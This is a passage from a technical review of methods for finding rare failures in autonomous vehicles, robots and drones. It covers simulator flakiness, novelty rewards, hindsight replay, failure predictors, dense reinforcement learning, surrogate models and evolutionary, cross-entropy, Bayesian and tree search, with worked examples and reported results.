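In those experiments, a less detailed test ran only 1.8 to 4 times faster than a detailed one. At those ratios, the filter case above would have lost time with a new policy. SimFusion also needs a graded score, such as the smallest distance between vehicles, so it reduces simulation time but does not replace a missing reward.

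### Replay needs a repeatable simulator

Go-Explore can return to a cell only if the same disturbances always lead to the same place. Many detailed simulators don't meet this condition. *On Determinism of Game Engines used for Simulation-based Autonomous Vehicle Verification* (2021) describes identical runs with cars and pedestrians in CARLA in which positions differed by up to 59 centimetres from their average, which can be enough to turn a collision at the crosswalk into a near miss. The variation stayed within acceptable limits only when the computer was at most 75% busy and the run stopped at the first collision.

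CARLA's own pedestrians are a further problem because, as *Using Causal Inference to Test Systems with Hidden and Interacting Variables* (2025) notes, they move at random even when the engineer fixes the simulator's seed. According to *Detecting and Mitigating Flakiness in REST API Fuzzing* (2026), Osikowicz, Shin and McMinn found in *Empirically Evaluating Flaky Tests for Autonomous Driving Systems in Simulated Environments* (2025) that a third of the driving scenarios they ran in CARLA could give inconsistent results.

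Small variations accumulate over a replay. If each step had a 1% chance of sending the run off course, a replay of 80 steps would reach the stored point only 45% of the time. The tester might then record a promising cell and often fail to return to it.

A policy that reacts to events could correct for some of this, and the second phase of the original Go-Explore was partly meant to make the policy cope with noise. But Koren and Kochenderfer's black-box tester receives only the starting conditions and its own past disturbances, so the policy's input stays the same even if the car brakes earlier than it did in the stored run. To react, the policy would need at least the positions of the car and pedestrian. A simulator that can save and restore its full state would remove the need for replay during the search, but an engineer would still have to reproduce the final failure.

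*Delta Debugging for Cyber-Physical Systems with Flaky Test Executions* (Valle, Ali and Arrieta, 2026) shortens a failing test by removing parts and rerunning the rest to see whether it still fails in the same way. Because a single run can mislead, it compares failures statistically over several runs. The shortened tests often reproduced the failure more reliably than the originals because they left out stretches where chance could change what happened.

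One of Valle and colleagues' three systems was a robot arm whose controller turns random noise into movements. The variation in that case comes mainly from the system under test, so a perfectly repeatable simulator would not be enough to make the results repeatable. They also cite *Evaluating the Impact of Flaky Simulators on Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* (Amini, Naseri and Nejati, 2023), in which rerunning tests changed the number of failures that search algorithms found. A tester's apparent success can therefore depend partly on random variation in the simulator.

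### Rewards for unfamiliar situations

Instead of returning to stored points, a tester can earn a reward for reaching situations it has rarely seen. Counting visits works poorly when the situation consists of many continuous numbers, since hardly any situation occurs twice. Random network distillation gets round this with two neural networks. One, $h$, has fixed random weights. The other, $\hat{h}$, trains to reproduce its output on every situation the tester meets. The novelty reward is the remaining error:

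$$r_{\text{novel}}(s) = \lVert \hat{h}(s) - h(s) \rVert^2 .$$

The output of $h$ is arbitrary and serves only as a target for the second network, $\hat{h}$, to learn. After many crossings with a pedestrian on the kerb, $\hat{h}$ predicts $h$ well in such situations and the reward shrinks. If the pedestrian then appears in the middle of the road for the first time, the prediction error is likely to be large.

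*Vulnerability-aware and Curiosity-driven Adversarial Reinforcement Learning Policy for Safety-Critical Scenario Generation*, by Cai, Cui and colleagues, uses this reward in a tester called VCAT. VCAT controls one car at a road junction and earns its main reward only for a collision with the car under test. A separate network estimates how well the car under test will do, based on a score that rises when that car reaches its destination and falls with acceleration and collisions. VCAT favours situations where this estimate is low. It also measures novelty using the network's internal representation of a situation, so features relevant to the estimate count for more.

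At a junction without traffic lights, random driving caused a crash in 1.2% of runs, and a standard reinforcement learning tester caused one in 21.6%. Adding the estimate of the other car's prospects barely changed the rate, to 22.2%, but adding a novelty reward as well raised it to 83.4%. The novelty reward also raised the crash rate from 3.5% to 46.0% for a left turn with traffic lights, and from 7.2% to 23.8% for a right turn. Two other reinforcement learning algorithms did slightly better on the right turn without a novelty reward, although one of them failed to learn at the other two junctions.

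These are large gains, but the failures were not especially rare. Random driving led to a crash about once every 50 to 100 runs, so even an untrained tester soon had collisions to learn from. The experiment doesn't show that novelty would help a tester find a fault that occurs once in 100,000 runs.

He, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Curiosity-Driven Testing for Sequential Decision-Making Process*, applied the same novelty measure to fuzzing, which makes small random changes to earlier inputs and tries them again. Their tester, CureFuzz, changes only the starting situation and then lets the system run. It keeps a pool of starting situations and picks the next one to change with a probability proportional to

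$$E = e^{-\alpha r} + e^{\beta i} + \gamma d .$$

Here $r$ is the system under test's score on its own task, $i$ is the average novelty of the run, and $d$ is how far a tiny change to the start moves the final situation. The constants $\alpha$, $\beta$ and $\gamma$ set the scale of each term. A starting situation is therefore more likely to come up again if the system performed badly from it, if the run was unfamiliar, or if small changes had large effects.

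He et al. tested five learned controllers for 12 hours each and repeated the experiment five times. The table gives the average number of crash-causing scenarios. MDPFuzz, an older fuzzer, uses a different measure of novelty. G-Model trains a generative model to produce varied scenarios.

| System under test | CureFuzz | CureFuzz without novelty | MDPFuzz | G-Model |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| CARLA driver, reinforcement learning | 295 | 46 | 120 | 158 |
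| CARLA driver, imitation learning | 181 | 53 | 86 | 113 |
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 268 | 46 | 183 | 138 |
| Cooperating robots | 85 | 29 | 52 | 185 |
| Two-legged walker | 658 | 367 | 126 | 281 |

Removing novelty cut the number of crashes found in every case, by a factor of 1.8 to 6.4. CureFuzz found the most crashes in every task except the one with cooperating robots, where G-Model found more than twice as many. Most of G-Model's crashes in that task involved robots near the edge of the permitted area, while CureFuzz's were more spread out, so G-Model's higher count came from a narrower set of situations.

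However, both versions of CureFuzz combined novelty with the score of the system under test, which gives a graded sign of trouble before any crash. An engineer without such a score could not expect the same results.

### Novelty is not danger

A novelty reward helps a tester find failures only if they make up a reasonable share of the unexplored situations, or if another signal keeps the search close to failures. When each scenario has hundreds of free parameters, far more of the new situations are safe than end in a crash. For example, a pedestrian who walks up and down the pavement in a new pattern puts the tester in an unfamiliar situation without ever coming near the car.

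Rewarding novelty may not help a tester find more faults. The original MDPFuzz paper reported that it did, but Mazouni and Gotlieb (2024), in *Policy Testing with MDPFuzz (Replicability Study)*, found serious bugs in the published program, including one that stored a run's final situation instead of its starting one. They rewrote the method from its description and tested it on seven systems with and without the novelty measure, using the same number of tests for each version. The version without it found 175% more faults in the aircraft system and 33% more in CARLA, and it found no fewer in any system.

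The calculation was also slow, taking MDPFuzz longer than running the tests on every system except CARLA. CureFuzz's networks are much faster, taking a few thousandths of a second per test, but speed alone cannot explain the replication's result, because each version ran the same number of tests. The two findings can both be right, since the tools measure novelty differently. Still, the evidence for CureFuzz comes from its own developers, as the evidence for MDPFuzz originally did.

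Mazouni and Gotlieb's hardest case was a simulated Moon lander that failed from about 0.5% of starting conditions. There, MDPFuzz did no better than random testing, with or without novelty. The failures were clustered, which a good search should have been able to exploit, but making small changes to earlier inputs didn't lead MDPFuzz to the clusters.

Chu, Yue and colleagues (2025), in *DiCriTest*, found a similar tension between variety and danger. On the aircraft system, their tester covered 135 regions of the scenario space, compared with 303 for random testing, but found 172% more failures. They also varied how strongly the tester favoured dangerous regions over little-tested ones. Favouring only little-tested regions produced 752 failures in 100,000 tests, favouring only dangerous ones produced 820, and giving danger a weight of 0.8 produced 973. Some exploration therefore helped, but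 a danger weight of 0.2 produced only 585 failures, fewer than either extreme.

### Learning from missed goals

An engineer can also direct exploration by telling the tester what kind of scenario to aim for. In goal-conditioned learning, the policy receives a goal $g$ along with the current situation and learns to reach many different goals. Ransiek, Plaum and colleagues (2024) used this approach in *GOOSE* to create dangerous manoeuvres for a car ahead of or alongside the system under test.

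GOOSE plans the other car's whole path at once. A smooth curve with five control points describes the car's position and speed over ten seconds. The tester shifts these points, runs the simulation and uses the result to shift them again, up to 200 times. Each learning step is therefore an entire simulated run, and the tester does not have to learn to steer moment by moment.

For a braking scenario, the goal might be a distance of zero between the cars, with acceleration limited to 8 metres per second squared and the steering angle to 0.7 radians. The reward is −1 for every attempt until the run meets all the conditions, and then 0. A run that ends with the cars one metre apart therefore earns no more than one that ends with them fifty metres apart. The printed formula gives 0 if either the distance or the limits are satisfied, but the explanation requires both.

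Hindsight experience replay learns from such misses. Suppose the tester aimed for a distance of zero and achieved six metres. The algorithm stores the attempt as a failure, then stores a copy as a success with the goal changed to six metres. GOOSE adds four relabelled goals, taken from later in the same sequence of attempts. The policy learns to reach six metres, then perhaps three. Because one network handles all goals, this experience can help it reach zero.

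Ransiek and colleagues tried three manoeuvres based on a UN regulation for automated lane keeping: braking in front of the car under test, cutting in, and leaving the lane to reveal another vehicle ahead. A standard reinforcement learning algorithm failed at all three. GOOSE's more advanced algorithm succeeded in only some training runs without hindsight replay, but learned all three manoeuvres quickly and consistently with it. The car under test was again a simple rule-based driver, which could accelerate and brake but not steer.

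Hindsight replay lets a tester learn from missed attempts without a distance reward, but an engineer still has to choose what the goals measure. On the left turn in Giamattei and colleagues' experiment, distance goals could have led a tester away from the crucial obstacle, just as the distance reward did. An engineer could make a blocked lane the goal instead, but only after finding out that TransFuser fails when the lane is blocked.

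## Can weaker systems, or data stripped of safe moments, supply the signal?

A system that almost never fails usually has weaker versions that fail often. When a neural network is learning to control a robot, the robot falls constantly at first and less often as training continues, and the training program can log every fall. Uesato and colleagues used such logs to make up for the missing signal. Their continuation approach learns where weaker versions of an agent fail and applies that knowledge to the finished agent.

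### A failure predictor trained on weaker versions

Each entry in the log records the starting condition $x$, the version of the agent $\theta$, and whether the agent failed. Here $\theta$ consists of how far training had progressed and, where the training program added random noise to the agent's actions, how much. A network $f$ learns from these entries to estimate

$$f(x, \theta) \approx P(\text{failure} \mid x, \theta).$$

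To test the finished agent, the engineer sets $\theta$ to that agent's values. The tester then draws starting conditions at random, runs the agent only from the one with the highest predicted risk, and repeats this with a fresh draw until the agent fails. Evaluating the network takes very little computation compared with a simulated run, so each draw can be large, with 1,000 starting conditions in a driving task and 10,000 in a humanoid one.

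This tester controls only the starting conditions of a run, which are the track shape for the car and the initial pose for the humanoid. If $f$ were perfect, the fastest way to find a failure would be to run the agent repeatedly from the riskiest start. Uesato and colleagues use random draws because an imperfect $f$ may be wrong about the start it scores as riskiest.

### Why the ranking matters more than the level

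A simple example shows how failures of a weak agent can help with a strong one. Suppose the true failure probability splits into two factors,

$$f_*(x, \theta) = g(x)\,h(\theta),$$

where $g$ measures how difficult the start is and $h$ how prone the version is to failure. Let a twisted pose have $g = 0.5$ and an upright one $g = 0.05$. An early version with $h = 0.2$ falls 10% of the time from the twisted pose and 1% from the upright one. For a finished version with $h = 0.0002$, the figures are 0.01% and 0.001%.

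The twisted pose is ten times as risky for both versions, but the early version produces falls to learn from a thousand times as fast. The predictor may get $h$ badly wrong for the finished agent, which hardly ever falls. This doesn't harm the search, because $h$ is the same for all 10,000 poses in a draw. Even if the predictor overstates every risk a hundredfold, the same pose still ranks highest.

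Real agents don't split so neatly, and the approach assumes that weak and strong versions fail in related ways. Suppose that late in training the humanoid learns a new way to regain its balance, which works from nearly every pose but fails from a slight crouch that older versions handled easily. The predictor would rank the crouch among the least risky poses, and a tester that runs only the riskiest of 10,000 poses would practically never try it. Random testing would still try it as often as it naturally occurs. Uesato and colleagues therefore suggest running both methods side by side, which at worst takes twice as much testing as random testing alone.

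A hand-written controller has no training log. Its engineers could perhaps use records from older releases of the software, but those would not include a fault introduced in the latest release.

### The savings in 2018

Uesato and colleagues tested five agents on each task. On the racetrack, where hitting a wall counted as a failure, random testing needed a median of 1,000 episodes to find a failure and the guided tester needed 5. For the humanoid, random testing needed a median of 110,000 episodes and the guided tester needed 33. The median reduction in episodes was 198-fold for driving and 3,100-fold for the humanoid.

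These figures are based on episode counts. Including the time to train the predictor, the search was 27 times faster for driving and 61 times faster for the humanoid, where it took about 76 minutes instead of 77 hours.

The number of poses drawn limits how many runs the predictor can save. If an agent falls once in 110,000 episodes, the failure probabilities of 10,000 random poses add up to about 0.09. Even a perfect choice among them would lead to a fall at most 9% of the time, so finding a fall would take at least 11 runs on average. The predictor's 33 runs were within a factor of three of that limit. With draws of 100,000 poses, the median dropped to 11 runs.

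Rerunning the logged failures without a predictor took a median of about 10,000 episodes to find a failure for the humanoid. One agent had learned to cope with all the recorded poses but still fell from others, so the predictor's ability to generalise from old failures to new poses was essential.

### Old failures go out of date, but the ranking survives

Biagiola and Tonella (2023), in *Testing of Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents with Surrogate Models*, replaced the random draws with a search. Their tool, INDAGO, changes a test configuration, such as the layout of a car park, step by step to raise the predicted risk. The predictor's gradient shows which number to change and in which direction. Across a parking task, a walking humanoid and a self-driving car, INDAGO found 50% more failures than Uesato and colleagues' sampling method. *The Pursuit of Diversity* (2025) extends INDAGO with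 a second objective that favours varied configurations.

Biagiola and Tonella warn that a failure during training may come from the agent's random exploration rather than a lasting weakness. In *DreamTest*, Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured how much exploration and later learning matter by rerunning logged configurations with the fully trained agents. The second column below is derived from their counts. The last two columns show how often their predictor ranks a randomly chosen failure above a randomly chosen pass, where guessing would give 0.5.

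| Task | Recorded failures that the finished agent passed | Ranking score, recorded outcomes | Ranking score, new outcomes |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Parking | about 60% | 0.832 | 0.817 |
| Humanoid | about 60% | 0.806 | 0.802 |
| DonkeyCar (driving) | about 40% | 0.830 | 0.829 |

In two of the tasks, more than half of the recorded failures no longer occurred with the finished agents, yet a predictor trained on those records ranked the finished agents' failures almost as well as it ranked the recorded ones. The factorised example would lead us to expect this. The result is weaker evidence for very reliable systems, because these agents still failed in 1.4% to 12.8% of configurations. Some of the changes in outcome were probably also due to chance, since on the humanoid nearly as many passes became failures as failures became passes.

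INDAGO's predictor uses only the configuration and the outcome of each run. DreamTest also uses what happened at every step. It trains a world model, a network that predicts the agent's next action, the next observation, and whether the run ends. From a new configuration $c$, the model generates $K$ imagined runs and gives the configuration the score

$$s(c) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\sum_t d_{k,t}\,\hat{y}_{k,t},$$

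where $d_{k,t}$ is the predicted probability that imagined run $k$ ends at step $t$, and $\hat{y}_{k,t}$ is the predicted probability that such an ending is a failure. Only the most promising configurations then go to the real simulator.

Xu and colleagues also changed the failure count to exclude configurations that matched a failure in the training log. INDAGO's recommended search starts from those logged failures, so it could otherwise get credit for finding them again. A configuration that differed only in the fourth decimal place still counted as new. With 50 simulator runs per method, the best versions of DreamTest found 14.5 new failures in parking (11.2 for the best rival predictor), 21.5 for the humanoid (17.6) and 12.2 in DonkeyCar (6.8). The humanoid difference could be due to chance.

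Failures are common in DonkeyCar. The finished agent left the road on 12.8% of tracks, so 50 random tracks would expose about six failures. DreamTest roughly doubled that number, while the best older predictor hardly improved on it.

### Removing the steps where nothing was at stake

When a tester acts throughout a run, most steps don't affect the outcome, even if the run ends in a crash. The learning algorithm also has to find the few that do. *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (Feng, Sun and colleagues, 2023) removes the other steps from the training data.

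Their definition compares $q(s,a)$, the expected future reward for taking action $a$ in state $s$, with $v(s)$, its average over the tester's policy. A state is uncritical if

$$q(s,a) = v(s) \quad \text{for every action } a,$$

which means that the tester's choice there makes no difference. A vehicle far behind the car under test can usually speed up or slow down for a moment without changing the chance of a crash. Dense reinforcement learning deletes these states and treats the critical ones on either side as neighbours.

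In one simulated crash on a three-lane highway, a vehicle cut in and made the car under test brake. After 28 uncritical steps, lasting 2.8 seconds, another vehicle changed lanes into the car's path. Many reinforcement learning algorithms pass credit for a crash back one step at a time and shrink it at each step. If each step kept 95% of the credit, these 28 steps alone would reduce it to 24%. They would also mix in value estimates that are still close to random, because the tester has seen so few crashes. Removing the uncritical steps lets the credit pass directly from the lane change to the cut-in.

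Deleting the uncritical steps leaves the gradient correct on average. In the policy gradient, a step contributes $q(s,a)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s)$, where $\theta$ now stands for the parameters of the tester's policy. In an uncritical state, the average contribution over all actions is

$$\sum_a \pi_\theta(a \mid s)\, v(s)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s) = v(s)\, \nabla_\theta \sum_a \pi_\theta(a \mid s) = v(s)\,\nabla_\theta 1 = 0 .$$

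The probabilities always add up to one, so their sum has no gradient. In a finite batch, however, these contributions don't cancel exactly, and what remains is noise. If $\rho$ is the share of steps that are critical, Feng and colleagues prove that

$$\text{Var}_{\text{dense}} \le \rho\,\text{Var}_{\text{all}},$$

provided that critical and uncritical steps make contributions of similar size. This is the curse-of-rarity argument applied to single steps instead of whole runs. A baseline would remove the same noise only if it estimated $v(s)$ accurately, which a tester with hardly any crashes to learn from cannot do.

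Feng and colleagues tested the idea with a reward of 20 points for a crash and nothing otherwise. The tester controlled the eight vehicles nearest to the car over 400 metres of highway, choosing one of 33 actions for each vehicle ten times a second. A standard algorithm made no progress when trained on all the data, but it learned to cause more crashes when trained only on critical steps. The filter had removed 80.5% of the runs entirely and 99.3% of all steps. According to the theorem, this cuts the variance by a factor of about 140 or more.

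A sparse reward with no bonus for getting close was therefore enough. But the rule for choosing which steps to keep still brought knowledge about danger into the training.

### What the speed-up of 1,000 to 100,000 times measures

Feng and colleagues obtained the headline figures on a different task, estimating how often a car would crash in ordinary traffic. The surrounding vehicles drive as people do in recorded data. At critical moments, the trained network sets the probability that one chosen vehicle makes a dangerous manoeuvre. Importance weights, as described earlier, then correct for the extra danger, so the estimate is right on average.

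The speed-up is the number of tests needed in ordinary traffic divided by the number needed in the trained traffic, when both estimate the crash rate to within 30% at 90% confidence. On a two-lane highway, the car crashed about once in 6.3 million tests of 400 metres each. That accuracy requires about 30 crashes in ordinary traffic, or 190 million tests. The trained traffic needed 91,000 tests, a speed-up of 2,100 times. Across seven highway settings, the speed-up ranged from 940 to 2,300 times.

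On the two-lane highway, the trained traffic caused a crash in about one of every 310 tests, 20,000 times the natural rate. This gain in finding crashes was larger than the gain in the estimate, which required about 290 crashes instead of 30 because they had unequal weights.

The figure of 100,000 comes from two test tracks, where a real car drove among virtual vehicles. The estimates settled after 156 and 117 tests, instead of the 25 million and 21 million that would have been needed in ordinary traffic. Testing with the full traffic model would still have taken around 10,000 laps, too many for a university group, so Feng and colleagues used a simplified model. The extra factor of about a hundred therefore appears to come more from the simpler traffic than from the learning method. None of the ratios includes the computation used for training, which ran on 500 processor cores.

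When the tester collected data with the policy it was still learning, crashes became more frequent during training, but the final estimate of the crash rate was too low. Once a policy stops trying a manoeuvre, its new data no longer include the crashes that manoeuvre would cause. Feng and colleagues avoided this problem by collecting all the data with a fixed policy that chose the dangerous manoeuvre 1% of the time.

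### When the judgement of criticality is wrong

Nobody knows $q(s,a)$ in advance, so engineers must approximate the set of critical states. Feng and colleagues used an estimate of the chance of a crash within about a second, designed to err on the high side. *Sparse Threats, Focused Defense* (2026), which trains driving policies to withstand attacks, has its adversary learn when to attack as well as how.

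Erring on the high side is sensible because keeping an uncritical step only adds noise, whereas discarding a critical one removes a contribution whose average is not zero. The tester then gets no training signal to cause the crashes that begin at that step. In the TransFuser experiments, for example, a one-second measure could discard the steering that led to the blocked lane if TransFuser was more than a second away at the time.

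Yang, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Testing Environment Generation for Connected and Automated Vehicles*, show that an estimated crash rate can fail to converge to the true one when the test traffic is designed around an inaccurate model of the car. In their scenario, a car overtakes two others, one of which may pull out at the same time. They used a surrogate model, a simple formula that predicts how the car under test will drive. When the model predicted more cautious driving than the car's actual behaviour, it missed situations that were dangerous for the car, so the test traffic seldom produced them.

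To fix this, Yang and colleagues combined three surrogate models: a normal, an aggressive and a cautious driver. With equal weights, the estimates were correct for all three cars they tested and needed 27 to 36 times fewer tests than testing in ordinary traffic. When they adjusted the weights for each car, using results from under 50,000 tests, the method needed 43 to 46 times fewer.

One of the three cars was identical to one of the surrogate models, which made the adjustment easier than it would be in practice. The method's proof of convergence requires that the models together flag every state that is critical for the real car. Using varied models makes this more likely, but an engineer testing a black-box car cannot check it directly.

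### Correcting a stand-in with a few real tests

The remaining approach accepts that the stand-in is wrong and measures by how much. Parashar, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Coverage Aware Active Evaluation for Failure Discovery with Paired Systems*, run a cheap stand-in many times and the target, the system they actually want to test, only a few times. They tried four pairs:

| Task | Cheap stand-in | Target |
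|---|---|---|
| Driving (nuPlan) | Open-loop playback of recorded scenes | Closed-loop simulation |
| Robot arm picking up a can (SIMPLER) | Photorealistic simulator | Similar simulator with extra visual noise |
| Four-legged robot | Simulated robot with a learned controller | Real robot with the maker's controller |
| Detecting vehicles (KITTI) | Synthetic copies of street images | Real street images |

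A surrogate model first learns from the few target results to predict how badly the target will do in other scenarios. To assess a new scenario $x$, the method looks at similar scenarios. For $n$ of them it has both a prediction for the target and a result from the stand-in, and for $k$ others it has only the stand-in's result. Rearranged slightly, the estimate of risk is

$$\mu(x) = \bar{y}_{\text{target}} + \beta\left(\bar{y}_{\text{stand-in}}^{(k)} - \bar{y}_{\text{stand-in}}^{(n)}\right), \qquad \beta = \frac{k}{n+k}\cdot\frac{\text{Cov}(y_{\text{target}},\, y_{\text{stand-in}})}{\text{Var}(y_{\text{stand-in}})},$$

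where the bars denote averages and the target values are predictions. Suppose the average predicted severity for the target is 0.4, while the stand-in averages 0.6 on the same scenarios and 0.8 on the larger set. The first set was apparently a little too easy. With $\beta = 0.5$, the estimate rises to $0.4 + 0.5 \times 0.2 = 0.5$. If the two systems' results are unrelated, $\beta$ is zero and the stand-in has no influence.

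The gain depends on the correlation $r$ between the two, because the correction multiplies the variance of the estimate by

$$1 - \frac{k}{n+k}\,r^2 .$$

On KITTI the correlation was about 0.5, so the variance could fall by up to 25%. In the failure regions of nuPlan it was about 0.15, which allows a reduction of only 2%. The stand-in likewise helped more on KITTI, where 24% of the chosen tests exposed a failure with it and 14% without it, for the same number of samples. On nuPlan, leaving it out slightly raised the share, from 32% to 35%, although the failures were a little less varied. The correction reduces only noise, so if the surrogate model is systematically wrong about the target, the estimate is wrong too.

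The method chooses its next tests by finding scenarios unlike those already tried, keeping the ones whose estimated risk exceeds a threshold, and spreading its choices among them. This exploration mattered most for the robot arm, where the only signal was whether it picked up the can. Without exploration, the method did about as well as random sampling.

Parashar and colleagues report finding up to twice as many failures as their baselines, but the gaps in their detailed results are mostly smaller. On nuPlan, 32% of the method's tests exposed failures, compared with 21% to 23% for random sampling. On the four-legged robot, 60% of the method's tests exceeded the lowest failure threshold, compared with 50% for a rival method that also combines two systems. The clearest advantage was in severe failures, which made up 20% of the method's tests on the robot and none of the rival's, though this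 comparison rests on two repetitions of 30 tests.

Some of the robot's failures are also debatable. The robot failed if it didn't follow the commanded velocity. It often stopped because its obstacle avoidance reacted to the cardboard boxes around the test area, and an engineer would normally want it to stop in front of a box.

The targets in these experiments failed often enough for a few tests to be informative. If a target failed once in 100,000 runs and the only signal were pass or fail, the first few dozen tests would almost certainly all be passes. A surrogate model trained on them would predict a pass everywhere, so the covariance and $\beta$ would both be zero. The method would then make no use of the stand-in, even though the stand-in was its only source of failures. A graded score such as time to collision avoids this, but it can mislead in the same ways as a surrogate reward.

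## When does direct search beat a learned tester?

Engineers can use a graded score to guide a direct search as well as to train a policy. They write a whole scenario as one list of numbers, run it, read off the score, and keep changing the list until the system under test fails. In the crosswalk scenario, the list holds up to 300 numbers.

The list cannot respond to the car as a policy can, but Corso and colleagues point out that search needs only a score for each finished run, not access to the simulator's state. The main drawback, they say, is that the space of possible lists grows exponentially with the length of the run. A policy applies the same rule at every step, so it does not get larger as runs get longer.

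### Evolutionary search

A genetic algorithm, the usual kind of evolutionary search, runs a population of random scenarios, then builds the next population mainly from those with the best scores. It keeps some scenarios unchanged. Crossover combines two scenarios, for example by taking the first four numbers from one and the last three from the other, and mutation changes numbers at random. The algorithm then repeats the process with the new population.

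*CORTEX-AVD* (Shimanuki, Nascimento and colleagues, 2025) used a genetic algorithm to make two cars collide at junctions in the CARLA simulator. Seven numbers described each scenario, including the cars' speeds and starting distances. A scenario scored 10 points for a collision, plus up to 4 for each of three measures: the smallest gap between the cars, the gap when they were approaching each other fastest, and the time to collision at that moment. The algorithm ran 30 generations of 100 scenarios, with about 10% survivors, 80% crossovers and 10% mutations.

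In 18,000 runs per method across six types of junction, the genetic algorithm caused 3,249 collisions and random sampling caused 2,482. Most of the gain came in the last ten generations, when the algorithm caused 75% more collisions than random sampling, compared with 10% more in the first 20.

Part of that late gain came from avoiding scenarios the simulator could not run. In the last ten generations, 529 of the algorithm's 6,000 scenarios were invalid, compared with 1,810 of the random ones. Among the scenarios that ran, 26% of the algorithm's ended in a collision, compared with 19% of the random ones.

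The seven numbers also included the speed and braking strength of the car under test, so the search could cause a collision by choosing a car that brakes weakly. Shimanuki and colleagues add that the algorithm tended to converge on local maxima, which are scenarios that score higher than any similar scenario but not the highest overall. Crossover produces few new scenarios once most of the population is alike.

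### The cross-entropy method

The cross-entropy method keeps a probability distribution over scenarios and shifts it towards those that came closest to failure. In each round, it draws a batch of scenarios from the distribution, keeps the most dangerous few, and fits a new distribution to them.

Take a crosswalk with only one free number, the pedestrian's acceleration $x$, which follows a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Suppose the car misses her by $2.5 - x$ metres, so it hits her when $x$ reaches 2.5. Random sampling would cause a collision about once in 160 runs. A first batch of five might look like this:

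| Acceleration | −0.8 | −0.1 | 0.4 | 1.0 | 2.0 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Miss distance (metres) | 3.3 | 2.6 | 2.1 | 1.5 | 0.5 |

None of the five is a collision. The method keeps the two closest, at 1.0 and 2.0, and computes a new mean and standard deviation:

$$\mu = \frac{1.0 + 2.0}{2} = 1.5, \qquad \sigma = \sqrt{\frac{(1.0-1.5)^2 + (2.0-1.5)^2}{2}} = 0.5 .$$

After one update based on five runs, a collision lies two standard deviations above the mean instead of two and a half. It should now happen about once in 44 runs, almost four times as often as before.

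The update works because the method temporarily accepts any miss of 1.5 metres or less. If it accepted only collisions, it would have no samples to fit. Corso and colleagues describe the usual solution, which is to reset the threshold each round so that a fixed share of the batch, often 1% to 20%, falls below it. The threshold tightens over the rounds until only actual failures qualify.

Small batches are risky. If the two closest runs had been at 1.0 and 1.2, the new mean would be 1.1 and the new standard deviation 0.1. A collision would then be 14 standard deviations away, so the search would almost never reach it. Larger batches and a minimum standard deviation reduce this risk.

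Engineers can also use the method to estimate how often a system fails, as long as they apply importance weights from the second round on, when the samples no longer come from the natural distribution.

With 300 numbers, the simplest version fits 300 separate bell curves. It can learn that the pedestrian should walk fast and that the sensor should misread her position, but not that the two must happen together. Fitting every pairwise relation as well would mean estimating 45,150 variances and covariances, far too many for a few dozen dangerous runs.

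### Bayesian optimisation

Evolutionary search and cross-entropy run many simulations, whereas Bayesian optimisation uses extra computation between runs to choose each one carefully. It fits a statistical model, usually a Gaussian process, to all the results so far. The model predicts the score of any untried scenario and estimates the prediction's uncertainty. A selection rule uses both to pick the next scenario, the simulator runs it, and the result is used to update the model.

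One common rule subtracts a multiple of the uncertainty from each predicted score and picks the scenario with the lowest result. Suppose the model predicts a miss distance of 1.0 metre for one scenario, with a standard deviation of 0.1, and 1.6 metres for another, with a standard deviation of 0.8. Subtracting two standard deviations gives 0.8 and 0, so the rule picks the second. Its predicted miss distance is larger, but the prediction is so uncertain that a collision is quite possible.

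Corso and colleagues consider the method a natural choice when each run takes a lot of time or computation, or when the same scenario can give different scores. But it scales poorly, because a standard Gaussian process needs about a thousand times as much computation for ten times as many runs. In a space with hundreds of dimensions, nearly every untried scenario is also far from any tried one, so the predictions are not very informative. Some versions therefore search one small region at a time, or a random low-dimensional slice of the full space.

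### Monte Carlo tree search

Monte Carlo tree search builds a scenario one choice at a time. Corso and colleagues class it as reinforcement learning, but the version that Lee and colleagues used on aircraft software returns a list of disturbances, as the other search methods do. Each round has four steps:

1. Selection: starting at the root, follow promising choices down the tree until they run out.
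2. Expansion: add one new choice at that point.
3. Rollout: finish the run with random or simple choices.
4. Backpropagation: use the result to update the average score of every choice on the path.

A common selection rule gives each choice its average score plus a bonus for being little tried:

$$\bar{R} + k\sqrt{\frac{\ln N}{n}},$$

where $n$ counts how often the search has taken the choice, $N$ counts how often it has reached that point, and the constant $k$ sets the size of the bonus. After 100 visits with $k = 1$, a choice that averaged 0.6 over 80 tries scores 0.84, and one that averaged 0.5 over 20 tries scores 0.98. The search takes the less tried one.

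Like Go-Explore, tree search reuses the beginnings of promising runs. It also suits scenarios that have parts instead of time steps. In the UAV Testing Competition, programs place boxes in the path of a simulated drone to make its obstacle-avoidance software fly too close to one of them. *SBFT Tool Competition 2024* (Khatiri, Saurabh and colleagues, 2024) describes an entry called TUMB, in which each level of the tree adds a box and each new branch at that level tries a different size or position for it. With 200 simulations for each of six missions, TUMB scored 52.00 points. The winner, which used a generative network, scored 53.69.

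### Search still needs a score

None of these methods needs a demonstration, but all of them depend on some safe runs scoring better than others. The score can be any measure of closeness to failure, such as miss distance or how robustly the run satisfies a formal rule. If the simulator reports only pass or fail, all safe scenarios score the same. A genetic algorithm then selects among them at random, the cross-entropy method has no near misses to fit, and tree search spreads its visits evenly across branches. Bayesian optimisation keeps a small advantage because its uncertainty estimates still steer it away from scenarios close to those it has tried, but this only spreads the tests more evenly.

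The humanoid in Uesato and colleagues' experiments fell about once in 110,000 runs. With pass or fail as the only score, a genetic algorithm with a population of 100 would go through about 1,100 generations before finding a fall. It could then make small changes to the failing scenario, which helps if failures cluster.

A misleading score harms search as much as it harms a learned tester. In the left turn from the MORLOT replication, getting closer to the car under test led away from the collisions. A genetic algorithm that minimised the same distance would face the same problem.

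### Screening candidates with a surrogate model

When one simulation takes minutes, every method is limited by how many it can run. A surrogate model reduces the number needed by predicting a scenario's score without simulating it. The tester can then score thousands of candidates and simulate only the most promising.

A simple simulator can serve as the predictor instead of a neural network. Shrinah and Eder's entry in the 2025 drone competition screened obstacle layouts with a simulator that used the drone's own path planner and ran about ten times faster than the full one (*Pseudo-Random UAV Test Generation Using Low-Fidelity Path Simulator*, 2025).

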